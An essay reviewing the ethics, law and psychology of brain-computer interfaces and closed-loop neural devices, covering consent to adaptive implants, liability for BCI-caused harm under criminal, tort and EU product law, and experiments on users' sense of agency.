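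Dasgupta and colleagues suggest using advance instructions to switch the device off, called Ulysses contracts after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. A patient might write, "If I ever become a compulsive gambler, please intervene", and clinicians could then act on it even if the patient later objected. Relatives could also report a change that the patient didn't notice or didn't mind.

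This works best for behaviour that other people can observe, such as gambling. It's less clear why the earlier self should have the final say about moods. The woman in the depression study had been ill since childhood, so her judgment before the implant came from a state that she and her doctors were trying to end. Her judgment of the device isn't neutral in either state.

A mood device can also affect judgments about other things. Kiener and Douglas, in *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, imagine Robert, who has bipolar disorder and a chip that evens out his emotions. He gets an offer for a stressful job far from his family, friends and therapist. Each time he starts to feel anxious about it, the chip calms him, so he becomes indifferent to the risks. He takes the job and his health suffers. Robert knows all the relevant facts, but the chip removes the anxiety that would have made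 him give them enough weight.

The radiologist's brain device could do the same. Her unease about a draft report may be the first sign that she has noticed a mistake in it, and a device that classifies unease as a lapse in concentration would suppress that unease. To detect the problem, the hospital would have to compare the accuracy of her decisions with the device on and off, because asking her whether it helps would not reveal it.

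A device that dampens emotion doesn't always make judgment worse. Kiener and Douglas also describe Taylor, who temporarily suppresses painful emotions to get through trauma therapy. His judgment suffers in the short term, but he becomes better able to run his own life. Severe depression or anxiety can distort judgment far more than the treatment does. The radiologist might well judge better with less anxiety, as long as the device doesn't suppress her doubts about the image.

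### Does more information make the user accountable?

Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016) compare two designs for an epilepsy device in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*. One detects and treats seizures without telling the patient anything. The other also shows her a traffic light, with red for a high risk of a seizure. They call the patient with the second device "in the loop".

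They argue that the patient without the light is partly responsible for agreeing to the implant but not accountable for the consequences of any particular seizure. The patient with the light has more autonomy and more responsibility. If she sees red and stays on her bicycle, she may be accountable for the crash. They compare the first patient with people who have implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart when they detect a dangerous rhythm. In observational studies, up to 13% of those patients received unnecessary shocks because the algorithm misclassified their heartbeat. The patients had no say in whether the device shocked them, so they can't be accountable for the effects.

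"In the loop" has a weaker meaning here than it has for Baum and Laux. The light gives the patient epistemic access, and she can respond by getting off the bicycle. She isn't a gate, because the device can stimulate without her approval, and she is a switch only if she can also stop the stimulation. Knowing the risk and being able to get off make her accountable for continuing to ride, but not for what the device does to her brain. She has this access only when the light works. If the device misses an approaching seizure, the light stays green, and she is no better placed than a patient without one.

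More information doesn't always give the user more control. Kiener and Douglas imagine Maya, a scientist whose device warns her of seizures. The warnings make her so anxious that they are almost as disabling as the seizures. After talking to her doctors, she switches them off, reasonably giving up some control over the device for more control over her life. Kiener and Douglas distinguish knowing that you have a device and what it generally does from knowing about each time it acts. They would give priority to the general knowledge and add the rest only when it helps the particular patient.

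Maya's choice still affects what she is accountable for, as Nina's and Rick's choices to use the wheelchair did. She can't be blamed for ignoring a warning she never received, but she could be criticized for taking up climbing after turning the warnings off.

All these patients at least chose their treatment for their own benefit. Legal scholars and ethicists have also discussed closed-loop devices that would detect and suppress aggressive or sexual impulses in convicted offenders. A court might offer one in exchange for parole. The offender could agree because he has long wanted to be rid of the impulse, and the device might then give him more control over his life. He could also agree only because the alternative is prison. Either way, the state has chosen which impulses to suppress, so his consent doesn't show that the goal is his. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management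 in forensic mental healthcare* recommends guidelines for using neurotechnology in this setting, and an international group is planning to develop them.

### One agent, two agents or a joint agent

The discussion so far has treated the device as something that acts on a person. Philosophers disagree about whether it could instead be part of the person who acts. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) ask what the answer would mean for mental rights, such as the right to mental integrity, which protect people against interference with their minds.

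Tesink and colleagues use the example of patient X, who agrees to a self-learning implant for depression. Her doctors tell her it will act on the serotonin system, as her earlier antidepressants did. After several months of learning, it starts stimulating the brain's dopamine-based reward circuits instead. This prevents a depressive episode but makes her euphoric and impulsive and weakens her self-control. They say her consent arguably didn't cover this, just as consent to removing a cyst doesn't cover another procedure the surgeon thinks of during the operation.

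Whether the device has infringed her rights depends on how it is related to her:

- Two agents: the device is separate from X and has interfered with her mind as another person might. If she didn't consent, it has infringed her rights.
- One agent: the device is so involved in producing her mental states that it has become part of her agency. The euphoria is then no more an infringement than an unwanted memory that comes to mind, because people generally hold rights against others and not against themselves.
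- A joint agent: X and the device sometimes act together and sometimes separately. It could infringe her rights only when they act separately, and it may be hard to say when that is.

Another difficulty for the joint account is that acting together usually requires each party to know what the other intends, and X has no access to the device's calculations. It seems odd to describe the switch to a different brain circuit as something they did together when she knew nothing about it.

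On the one-agent account, the more of X's mental life the device controls, the stronger the case for treating it as part of her, and the weaker her claim against it. Tesink and colleagues recognise that this could leave people with too little protection and suggest that other safeguards may have to take over. But the result could equally be a reason to doubt the account. Influencing a person's states doesn't seem enough to make a device part of her. She might also have to endorse what it does, or at least be able to reject it.

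The argument also assumes that the device can be a moral agent in a minimal sense, which requires only that it acts autonomously, interacts with its surroundings and adapts. Kellmeyer and colleagues accept something similar for learning devices that their engineers can't fully predict. Stricter accounts require consciousness, and on those accounts the device can't infringe anyone's rights. Tesink and colleagues doubt that the designer or doctor infringed them either, since neither controlled the particular stimulation. That conclusion seems hasty, because someone decided to let the device try new circuits. In the real depression study, the researchers chose the site, the threshold, the length of each burst and the daily limit, so changing the circuit would have been their decision. An engineer who removes such limits has less control over each burst but still chose to remove them.

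Who counts as the infringer affects what the people around the device are responsible for. If the device is a separate agent wronging X, a doctor who knows this and leaves it running may be complicit. If the device is part of X, no other agent is wronging X, so the doctor has no such wrong to be complicit in but may still be negligent.

### Can the device be a helper?

Relational accounts of agency start from the fact that people rarely act entirely alone. Tesink and colleagues quote Sara Goering and her co-authors, who say that agency often involves other people recognising one's intentions and helping to carry them out. A friend who finishes the sentence of someone who struggles to speak can make that person more of an agent. Goering and her co-authors suggest that users might come to see a neural device in the same way, as a "supportive helper" or part of a "co-agency". *Identifying Relational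 Applications of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment Resistant Depression* (2024) discusses the claim that closed-loop stimulation is therefore no threat to autonomy.

An outside influence doesn't always make an action less one's own. Kiener and Douglas describe Alex, a student with epilepsy whose device makes him feel a strong urge to rest when a long study session might cause a seizure. He finds the urge hard to resist, but without it he would keep working and have more seizures. If he wants this help, the device supports his agency even though it overrides what he wants at the time.

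But a friend at the funeral knows why someone is crying, and if she tries to cheer him up too soon, he can ask her to stop. The mood device has only the brain signal to go on, and its user may not know that it is doing anything. So relational accounts support some devices and count against others. A device is more like a helper if it serves an aim the user has on reflection and if the user, or people the user trusts, can correct it.

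*From trade-offs to translation*, a roadmap for neurotechnology, similarly argues that consent given once is not enough for devices that keep adapting, and that users and clinicians must be able to understand what a device does over time, audit it and intervene. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed clinical studies of such devices and found that explicit ethical assessments were rare. So there is little evidence about whether users experience the devices as helpers.

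### When AI guesses what the user wants

A BCI can also steer its user without stimulating the brain, by using AI to fill in what a weak brain signal leaves out. Engineers sometimes call such an AI a copilot. Soekadar and colleagues describe a wheelchair with a robotic arm and a camera that recognises everyday objects, such as a bottle of water. The system reads brain activity and eye movements from outside the skull. When it detects that the user wants the bottle, the AI plans the movement and the arm grasps the bottle. With further signals, the user makes the arm lift the bottle to their mouth.

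This is goal selection, as with the wheelchair told to drive to the bathroom, and it spares the user from directing every movement. The stages also help, because a user who didn't want the drink could withhold the next signal. But the AI can pursue only goals it recognises. If there are a bottle and a cup on the table and the AI can recognise only the bottle, it will tend to treat a reach for the cup as a reach for the bottle.

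Language gives the AI more room to change the goal. Kellmeyer and colleagues consider a completely paralysed person who spells with a BCI while a learning algorithm helps choose the letters. They think this can still strengthen the person's autonomy, since the alternative may be not communicating at all. They suggest that the user should give final approval to the result. A user spelling "water" can easily tell whether the algorithm has supplied the right last three letters.

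A chatbot can go further and draft the whole reply. Suppose a friend asks the user if she would like a visit on Sunday. The chatbot listens to the question and offers "Yes, I'd love that" and "Sorry, I'm too tired this week". She picks the first reply. She might have wanted to ask who else was coming, but writing that herself could take several minutes while her friend waits.

| | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the means? | Who can refuse? |
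|---|---|---|---|
| Depression stimulator | The patient and her clinicians, in advance | The device times each burst, within limits that people set | The patient can ask to end treatment but can't refuse a burst she doesn't feel |
| Robotic arm | The user, from among the objects the AI recognises | The AI plans the reach and grasp | The user, by withholding the next signal |
| Spelling aid | The user | The user and the algorithm choose letters together | The user, when she approves the text |
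| Chatbot-drafted reply | The chatbot proposes goals and the user picks one | The chatbot writes the words | The user, if she has the time and energy to write her own |

In both language cases, the user must formally approve the output before it is used, but her approval means something different in each. With the spelling aid, she compares the output with a word she already had in mind. With the chatbot, she is closer to the radiologist who opens the AI's draft before forming her own reading. Her approval shows only that she found one of the replies acceptable, not that it was what she wanted to say. Her friend can't tell the difference from the reply alone, but could learn more by asking a follow-up question and giving her time to answer in her own words.

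## Who is liable in law for what a brain-computer interface does?

Philosophers can leave open whether a movement made through a BCI was the user's action, but courts dealing with an injury have to decide whether to punish anyone and who should pay. Criminal law deals with punishment and usually requires fault. Tort law, the part of civil law that covers compensation for harm, sometimes makes people pay even when they were not at fault.

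### A crime without a movement

Most serious crimes require both a guilty mind, such as an intention to injure, and a guilty act. The act normally has to be voluntary, which lawyers often take to mean a bodily movement that the person willed. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on for their criminal laws, defines an act as "a bodily movement whether voluntary or involuntary". Under the Code, a person is guilty only if their conduct includes a voluntary act or a failure to do something they were physically able to do. Reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep are not voluntary.

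This rule protects people whose bodies moved without their willing it. A BCI creates the reverse problem. Suppose a completely paralysed man uses one to make a robotic arm stab his nurse. He intended the stabbing and caused it, but he made no bodily movement. Rainey (2024), in *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology*, describes this as a case in which the mental part of a crime is separated from the physical part. Killing with a remote-controlled drone doesn't raise the same difficulty, because the pilot moves a joystick.

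Prosecutors can sometimes rely on an earlier act instead. In People v. Decina (1956), New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of a driver who had killed four children during an epileptic seizure, because he knew he was prone to seizures and drove anyway. By the same reasoning, a BCI user who puts on a headset has made a voluntary movement. But this argument is better for proving recklessness than intention, since he may not have decided to stab anyone until an hour later. It doesn't work if a nurse put the headset on him.

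Few people would want the paralysed man to escape conviction for this reason. There are several ways to close the loophole:

- Treat the device as part of the body. A prosthetic arm does the work of an arm, so a court could count its movements as bodily movements. This would cover Bob's robotic arm but hardly a robot he sends out for groceries, and criminal courts are not supposed to stretch a statute to reach new conduct.
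- Find the act inside the head or the device. Thompson (2021), in *Committing Crimes with BCIs*, considers the user's neural firings, his mental states and the electrical activity in the BCI. Thompson assesses them with tests adapted from the law of causation, one of which asks whether the result would have occurred without the thing in question. The conclusion is that the guilty act is either the neural activity or the device's activity, depending on how well the device is integrated with the user.
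- Change the definition. Rainey and colleagues think the law should mostly treat BCI action like any other action, and they want it to broaden the idea of a "willed bodily movement". A new definition might include mental acts that produce an effect in the outside world.

Thompson's approach would require courts to work out how integrated a device is before they could say what the defendant did. That is a lot of effort to reach a verdict few would dispute. Changing the definition is simpler but raises the worry that people could be punished for their thoughts.

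The law has traditionally not held people liable for their thoughts. Suppose someone has sexual fantasies about a colleague, who finds out and is distressed. If the person fantasizing could have foreseen the distress, the fantasy was a mental act with an effect in the outside world. Legislators could avoid treating the fantasy as an act in law by defining an act as any willed physical movement, bodily or not. But then the head of a multinational company, asleep in New York, might count as acting through the machines in all its factories.

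A narrower definition could cover only mental acts by which people operate a device that reads their brain activity. BCI users would still lose some freedom of thought, because a mental command could be a crime for them when the same thought would be lawful for anyone else. That seems acceptable for deliberate commands, since the law would punish the stabbing rather than the wish to stab. It would be much harder to justify for images that come to mind involuntarily, like Paul's image of throwing water at a colleague, so the definition should exclude those.

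### Intention, carelessness and known risks

In most accidents, nobody intended harm, so the dispute is about carelessness. *Legal Liabilities of BCI-Users* (Bublitz, Wolkenstein and colleagues, 2018) examines such cases using principles drawn mainly from continental European law. According to a summary by INTERFACES, the research project that produced the paper, it found that existing criminal and tort law can deal with most scenarios. The user will usually be responsible, even if a computer controlled the harmful movement and even if its output came from a self-learning algorithm.

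Liability is easy to establish for a user who deliberately causes harm, once the law recognises a BCI command as an act. A user who pays too little attention can be liable for negligence. Bublitz and colleagues argue that even an attentive user can be negligent or reckless, because it is enough to use a machine that may foreseeably act in unforeseeable ways. The fault then lies in the decision to use the machine where an error could hurt someone, as in the moral argument about Nina and Rick.

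Kiel-Chisholm (2024), in *Applying the Brain-Computer Interface Discourse to Negligence*, works through the Australian rules. The example is a driver with brain-controlled prosthetic legs who fails to give way at a junction and hits another car. The driver owes other road users the same duty of care as anyone else. Under Queensland's statute, a person breaches such a duty by failing to take precautions against a risk if:

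1. the person knew or ought to have known of the risk;
2. the risk was not insignificant; and
3. a reasonable person in the same position would have taken the precautions.

On the third point, the court considers how probable and serious the harm was, how burdensome the precautions would have been, and how socially useful the activity is. A BCI user's precautions include undergoing training and learning the device's limitations. Kiel-Chisholm expects courts to draw on scientific and ethical research about BCIs. Much of that research would count against users, because it is harder to claim that an accident was unforeseeable when researchers have documented the device's unreliability.

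Courts also have to decide how much skill to expect of BCI users. They generally ask what a reasonable person would have done and ignore the defendant's own characteristics, though they make allowances for children. Kiel-Chisholm suggests that BCI users could also argue for a different standard, because a device that interprets neural signals is not equivalent to a biological limb. Cases on learner drivers weigh against this argument, because English and Australian courts have held learners to the standard of a competent driver even though they can't yet meet it.

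A driver with prosthetic legs would probably get the same answer, since he could have taken a taxi. The same reasoning would be harsher on Nina, who needs her wheelchair to leave the house. A court could give some weight to that need when considering the social usefulness of what she was doing. Bublitz and colleagues, who also considered the UN convention on the rights of disabled people, suggest reconsidering negligence liability for BCIs that restore lost functions.

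Yet they also think strict liability is the right standard in tort law for machines with unforeseeable effects. Under strict liability, the user pays for the harm even if she took every reasonable precaution. This has one advantage for her over negligence, which is that she can be held liable without being found at fault. But it would be a heavy burden for a disabled person with little money, unless an insurer or a public fund paid. Without that support, the proposal fits poorly with their concern for users of restorative devices.

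These rules leave fewer responsibility gaps than the moral arguments about control might suggest, because liability doesn't require blame. The remaining gap is mostly in proof, since it may be impossible to tell after an accident whether the person or the BCI initiated the movement. *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* adds that intended harm and decoding errors may be particularly hard to tell apart in young patients, whose frontal lobes are still developing. This doubt should help the defendant in a criminal trial. It matters much less in a strict-liability claim against the user, but a great deal to anyone seeking compensation from the manufacturer.

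### Products that keep learning

Kiel-Chisholm assumes that the BCI works the way its regulator approved, and leaves malfunctions to product liability, the law on harm from defective products. In the EU, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The original rules date from 1985, and lawyers disagreed about whether they covered software.

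The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly includes software and AI systems. It applies to products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so the old rules will still govern claims about older BCIs. The directive makes three changes that matter for a decoder that keeps learning after its sale.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must now consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. If a wheelchair has learned to take corners too tightly, the company can't excuse it by pointing out that it drove well in the factory.

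A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product was sold. That defence is no longer available if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update needed for safety.

The third change makes claims easier to prove. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules can't fill every gap in the evidence. For example, the records may show that the decoder classified a signal as "forward", but not whether Nina wanted to go forward.

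Manufacturers still have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can choose to exclude it. The defence probably wouldn't help a manufacturer whose decoder confuses imagining a movement with intending one, because that problem is already well known. The manufacturer would do better to argue that such confusion isn't a defect, because people aren't entitled to expect something no decoder can do. The claimant could reply that the device should then have had a pause before each movement or a separate stop button.

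The manufacturer is one of several other possible defendants. *Emergent Neurotechnologies and Challenges to Responsibility Frameworks* (Cabrera and Carter-Johnson, 2021) discusses deep brain stimulation and adds the surgeon who implanted the device, the neurologist who programmed it and criminals who might hack it. A claim against the surgeon or neurologist would usually be for professional negligence.

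### One wheelchair, four causes

Suppose Nina's BCI wheelchair breaks a bystander's ankle in an EU country, and the chair is recent enough to fall under the new directive. Who would probably have to pay depends on what went wrong.

If Nina was looking at the window display while the chair followed her commands exactly, she would probably be liable for negligence, as a distracted driver would be. The manufacturer might also be liable if the chair required unrealistic concentration.

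Liability is harder to assign when a stray signal moves the chair. The signal could come from Nina, if she vividly pictured going into the shop without deciding to, or from electrical interference outside her brain. She would probably be liable for a stray thought if she knew the chair reacted to such thoughts and took it into a crowd anyway, or if the country imposed strict liability on users. If the interference came from the shop's security gate, the manufacturer would be the more likely defendant, since people are entitled to expect a wheelchair to work near ordinary shop equipment.

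Suppose Nina gave the command to stop and the decoder read it as "forward". The manufacturer would probably have to pay if the chair made more errors than its users had been led to expect, or if a cheap obstacle sensor would have prevented the collision. But all decoders make some errors, and a court might find this one was as safe as anyone could expect. The bystander would then have to claim against Nina. Bublitz and colleagues' argument about foreseeable risk would support that claim, but a court might decide she was not negligent because she had trained properly and driven slowly. In that case, if the country had no strict liability for users, the bystander might get nothing.

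A faulty update is the clearest of the four causes. If the manufacturer sent out new software overnight and the chair then stopped responding to "stop", the manufacturer would probably be liable. If a clinic had entered the wrong settings, the claim would be against the clinic. Nina would be at fault only if she had noticed the problem or received a warning and gone out anyway. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (Burwell, Sample and Racine, 2017) mentions a BCI wheelchair that fails while its user is crossing a street. Nina might be hurt in a failure like that, and the directive would allow her to claim as well.

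If the chair was defective and Nina was also careless, the manufacturer can't use her carelessness to reduce what it owes the bystander, though national law may let it recover a share from her afterwards. She is unlikely to face a criminal charge in any of these cases unless she ignored an obvious danger.

### An imagined trial

These are predictions, and it isn't clear that any court has yet decided a case about an injury caused by a BCI. Legal writers often rely on invented cases. Rainey imagines a trial forty years from now over a collision between two drivers, Smith and Jones, who both wore closed-loop devices meant to improve their concentration. Both deny blame. Smith says his device made him an especially careful driver, while Jones says he wasn't fully in control because his device was influencing his brain.

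If the manufacturers testify that the devices work, they support Smith, but they also support Jones's claim that the devices can change what a driver's brain is doing. A victory for Smith might make driving without a device seem irresponsible, while a victory for Jones would suggest that regulators had allowed an unsafe product on the market.

Under ordinary negligence rules, neither argument is likely to succeed. The court would ask how each man drove, and Jones chose to wear the device that he says took away his control. His defence would be stronger if the device were a medical implant, like the depression stimulator, that he needed and couldn't feel working. Cabrera and Carter-Johnson discuss the prediction that blaming a brain implant could become a common defence.

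Some researchers would rather not wait for the courts. heise online's *Brain-Computer Interface* reports that Bublitz and Philipp Kellmeyer, who also wrote about the epilepsy traffic light, are among those calling for a moratorium on implanted BCIs for non-medical purposes until their effects on the mind are better understood. A moratorium would stop people like Rick from getting implants but would leave Nina's legal position unchanged.

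### What researchers and the public think

In a survey of 145 researchers at an international BCI conference in California in 2010, about 65% mostly or completely agreed that users are responsible for what they do and say through a BCI, and 21.5% didn't know. Many commented that responsibility would depend on things such as the decoder's accuracy, the user's competence and whether the user knew the system was unreliable. A court would want to establish much the same facts about Nina's accident. The respondents may have had a stake in the answer, since some of them develop the devices that might otherwise be blamed.

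The German public gave a similar answer. In *Thoughts Unlocked by Technology*, Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in 2018. Of these, 76.1% agreed that the user is responsible for actions carried out through a BCI, 18.1% were neutral and 5.8% disagreed. Slightly fewer (69.1%) agreed that such an action is still a human action. Just over half (56.3%) favoured legal regulation of BCIs, and 44.6% thought people should need a licence to use one.

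Neither survey shows that people would hold the user liable for a decoding error. The German participants responded to a general statement about responsibility, which didn't mention errors or distinguish legal from moral responsibility. Only 7.6% said they had ever tried a BCI, so most were probably relying on a two-minute video they had just watched, in which a paralysed person moved a robotic arm and a woman flew a drone. It is easy to hold the user responsible when the device does what the user wants, as it did in both of these examples.

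People who have used BCIs seem less willing to accept responsibility. Schmid and colleagues earlier interviewed 24 people who had used the devices for non-medical purposes, and report that users tend to deny responsibility, at least for unsuccessful or harmful actions. That may be self-serving, but they also know what it is like when a BCI does something they didn't ask for.

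## Does feeling in control show who is in control?

When BCI users disown a device's mistakes, they rely partly on how the movement felt. Psychologists who study the sense of agency have tested how closely people's feeling of control matches the control they actually have. Their results matter for oversight because the obvious way to find out whether a radiologist is in charge of her reports is to ask her.

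### Two explanations of the feeling

One explanation for the feeling of control is based on how the brain controls movement. When you reach for a cup, your brain predicts what you will see and feel, then compares the prediction with what happens. If the two match, you feel that you moved your hand. If your hand ends up somewhere else, the movement feels less like your own.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed instead that people infer their agency, much as they infer other causes. On this account, you feel that you caused an event if you thought about it just beforehand, the thought fits the event, and no other cause is obvious. *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) mentions Ouija boards, whose players move the pointer themselves but feel that they don't. Wegner's account explains this well, because the players often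 have no word in mind beforehand and can see other people's hands on the pointer.

Many researchers now combine the two explanations. According to *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review by Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), people seem to draw on several cues, including bodily signals and what they know of the situation, and give more weight to the reliable ones. The review also distinguishes the immediate feeling of agency from the judgment of agency, which a person makes when asked. On all these accounts, people rely on signs that usually accompany control, so they can be wrong when the signs are present without it. In one experiment the review describes, participants felt they had caused an event that had another cause, because it matched their prediction.

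### Measuring the feeling with a clock

People who are asked whether they caused something may give the answer they think is correct. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, used a less direct measure. Nine people watched a clock hand that went round every 2.56 seconds and pressed a key whenever they liked. A tone followed a quarter of a second later. In some blocks they reported where the hand was when they pressed the key, and in others where it was when they heard the tone. The researchers compared these reports with ones the same people gave when there was only a key press or only a tone.

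When the key press led to a tone, people placed the press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the interval seemed 61 milliseconds shorter. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the hand twitch before the tone, people instead placed the twitch 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later. A magnetic click that caused no twitch hardly changed the perceived timing. Haggard and colleagues called the shortening of the interval after a key press "intentional binding", and other researchers have since used it to measure the sense of agency. Some use a simpler version in which people estimate the interval.

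In a second experiment, twelve students pressed a key and heard a tone 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds later. When the delay was the same throughout a block, the perceived time of the tone shifted towards the key press by 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds respectively. When the delays varied unpredictably, the shift at the 250-millisecond delay was only 32 milliseconds. The students caused every tone, so binding depends on timing and predictability as well as on who acted.

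### Reversing a BCI's movements

A brain-computer interface (BCI) lets researchers separate the brain's command from the movement that follows, which is hard to do in a healthy person. Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, worked with a man who couldn't move his hands after a neck injury. Electrodes in his motor cortex picked up his attempts to move, and a sleeve on his forearm stimulated the muscles to move his hand.

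The researchers told him which movement to attempt, such as opening his hand. Once the decoder had recognised the command, they either let the hand carry it out or made it do the opposite. A screen covered his hand and showed a virtual one, which could also do either. After each trial he said whether he had generated the movement. In the experiment that varied both kinds of feedback, he answered as follows:

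| Virtual hand he saw | Real hand he felt | Said he generated the movement |
|---|---|---|
| As commanded | As commanded | 100% |
| Opposite | As commanded | 68.9% |
| As commanded | Opposite | 52.2% |
| Opposite | Opposite | 7.6% |

His answers followed the feedback closely, and what he felt influenced them somewhat more than what he saw. This fits the comparison account. But his "no" answers were right only in the sense that the movement didn't match his command. His command still triggered the reversed movements, though he didn't control what they would be. Bob would need to know the same thing about the punch, whether it matched the command.

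The feedback also affected how well the BCI worked. The decoder identified his command more accurately when his real hand did what he intended. After a reversed movement, activity in his motor cortex came to look more like the movement his hand had made than the one he had attempted. In one of the two mixed conditions, the decoder was also more accurate on trials where he felt in control, even though the feedback was the same. It isn't clear whether the feeling helped the decoder or better decoding produced the feeling.

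Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, used the clock method with the same man. He used the BCI to squeeze a ball, and a tone sounded 300 milliseconds after the movement began. The researchers removed one part of the sequence at a time. They closed his hand when he did not intend to move, left it still when he did, or left out the tone.

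When the sequence was complete, he judged that his intention came only 71 milliseconds before the movement. Without the intention, he judged the movement to be about 170 milliseconds later than in the complete sequence. Without the movement, he judged the intention to be about 200 milliseconds earlier. Noel and colleagues conclude that intention and action are perceived as closer together in time when both occur, just as Haggard and colleagues had found for actions and their effects. The perceived time of the tone didn't shift significantly in either case, though, so in this comparison removing the intention had no detectable effect on the tone's shift toward the action, which was the larger part of binding in 2002.

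Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, went back to the trials in which the man saw one movement and felt the other. They found that a slow rhythm in his motor cortex helped to predict his answer. The prediction depended on where the rhythm was in its cycle about a quarter of a second before the movement, when he had no feedback yet. So he could give the same command and get the same feedback, but feel differently about the movement because of the state his brain was in just before it.

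These three papers share one participant, so they are not three independent confirmations. Hundreds of trials are enough to show that the effects were real in him, and that a person can experience BCI movements as his own. They can't show how common this is or whether other users would give similar percentages. He was an expert user, he placed events about half a second before they happened, and his brain may have changed after his injury. Bertoni and colleagues found a similar link between brain rhythms and felt agency in healthy volunteers, which supports the brain-rhythm result but not the others.

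### A hand that closed by itself

The experiment with healthy volunteers also produced a clear case of people feeling in control when they weren't. Thirty people wore scalp electrodes and imagined squeezing their right hand while a screen showed a virtual hand over the real one. They first trained with a working decoder. In the main experiment, the decoder controlled the virtual hand in only a third of the trials. In the rest, the hand closed about four seconds after the start signal, regardless of the volunteers' brain activity.

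On a scale from 1 to 9, the volunteers rated their sense of having generated the movement at 5.75 on average in the fake trials and 5.57 in the real ones, which is not a significant difference. These averages are weak evidence, because the researchers had told everyone to use the whole scale and treat 5 as the midpoint. When the researchers explained afterwards that most of the trials were fake, all thirty volunteers said they had been unaware of it, which is stronger evidence.

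Both explanations of agency can account for this. The hand always made the movement the volunteers were imagining, the thought came before the movement, and they saw no other cause. The delay didn't reveal the trick because they had learned that a real command also took several seconds.

A radiologist could be fooled in much the same way. Suppose a software fault releases every report after two minutes, whether or not she has signed it, and she usually signs at about that time. She would feel that she was releasing the reports. She would discover the fault only if she left one unsigned and checked whether it went out anyway.

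### What assistance does to the feeling

Assistance usually leaves the person with part of the work. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked thirteen people to supervise a simulated aircraft and change its heading when another aircraft appeared on its route. None had particular expertise in flying. There were four levels of automation:

1. The person chose a new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to engage it.
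2. The computer chose the heading, and the person dialled it in and engaged it.
3. The computer chose the heading and dialled it in, and the person only engaged it.
4. The computer did everything while the person watched.

A message then told participants whether they had avoided the other aircraft, and they estimated how long the message had taken to appear. Their estimates grew with each level of automation, which means binding weakened. They also gave lower ratings of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. The change in binding was clear at delays of 1.5 and 2.25 seconds but not at 0.75 seconds. The highest level had no key press, so participants timed the interval from a light and a sound instead, which makes that level harder to compare with the others.

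The first three levels are the most relevant to oversight. In each of them, the new heading took effect only when the person pressed the button, so the person could always block it. Yet people felt less in control as the computer took over more of the decision-making before the button press. A radiologist who approves finished drafts is closest to the third level.

Coyle and colleagues found a less gradual change. In their experiment, 24 people used a mouse to hit targets on a screen while software pulled the cursor towards the nearest one. A beep followed each hit, and people estimated the delay. Without help they underestimated it by 17 milliseconds on average, and with mild help by 16. With medium help they overestimated it by 10 milliseconds, and with strong help by 5. Coyle and colleagues suggest that a computer may be able to help up to a tipping point without reducing the sense of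 agency. This suggestion rests on a difference of only about 26 milliseconds between mild and medium help, in a task where the software almost never mistook the person's goal.

People can also fail to notice a loss of control when they succeed. Limerick and colleagues describe a similar joystick experiment in which taking control away from people weakened binding when they missed the target, but not in the same way when they hit it. If this carries over to radiology reports, a radiologist whose assistant is usually right may not feel how little she contributes.

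People can also be in control without feeling it. In another experiment covered by the review, people shared a task with a partner hidden behind a screen, and either of them could cause a tone. Binding occurred with a human partner, whichever of them had caused the tone, but disappeared with a computer partner, even on trials where people knew they had caused the tone themselves.

The number of options also affects the sense of agency, as it did in the drone experiment. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review of human–machine interaction, describes an earlier experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most alternatives and weakest when they had only one. It also covers research on coercion, in which both those who gave orders and those who received them felt less agency than when they acted freely. Similarly, if a hospital manager tells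 staff to follow the assistant, the manager and the staff might each feel that the decision was not quite theirs.

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) discusses the proposal that a weak sense of agency is one reason operators cope badly when automation fails and they have to take over. This is plausible but hard to test outside a laboratory, because operators who feel out of control have often also lost practice and lost track of what the system is doing.

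### How BCI users explain their mistakes

People who have spent months with a brain-computer interface (BCI) can say more about how they explain its behaviour than laboratory participants, who answer a question about a movement they have just seen. For *What is it like to use a BCI?* (2020), Kögel, Jox and Friedrich interviewed nine people with physical impairments, eight of whom had managed to operate a BCI.

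All eight users felt that they were the ones acting, and they readily took credit for successes. Karl said the high success rate made him feel that he was choosing the options in a painting program himself. Walter estimated that about 95% of his commands worked and said he was the active one even when the wrong command came out.

They were less consistent about failures. Neil and Nicole, who both had implants, often suspected the hardware or software. Walter and Wolfgang tended to blame their own lack of concentration, but Wolfgang also wondered whether the measurements had been poor or the computer had needed more time. Karl felt responsible for what he did voluntarily but less so for system errors. His rule is sensible, but a user can apply it only if she can tell her own voluntary actions from the system's errors.

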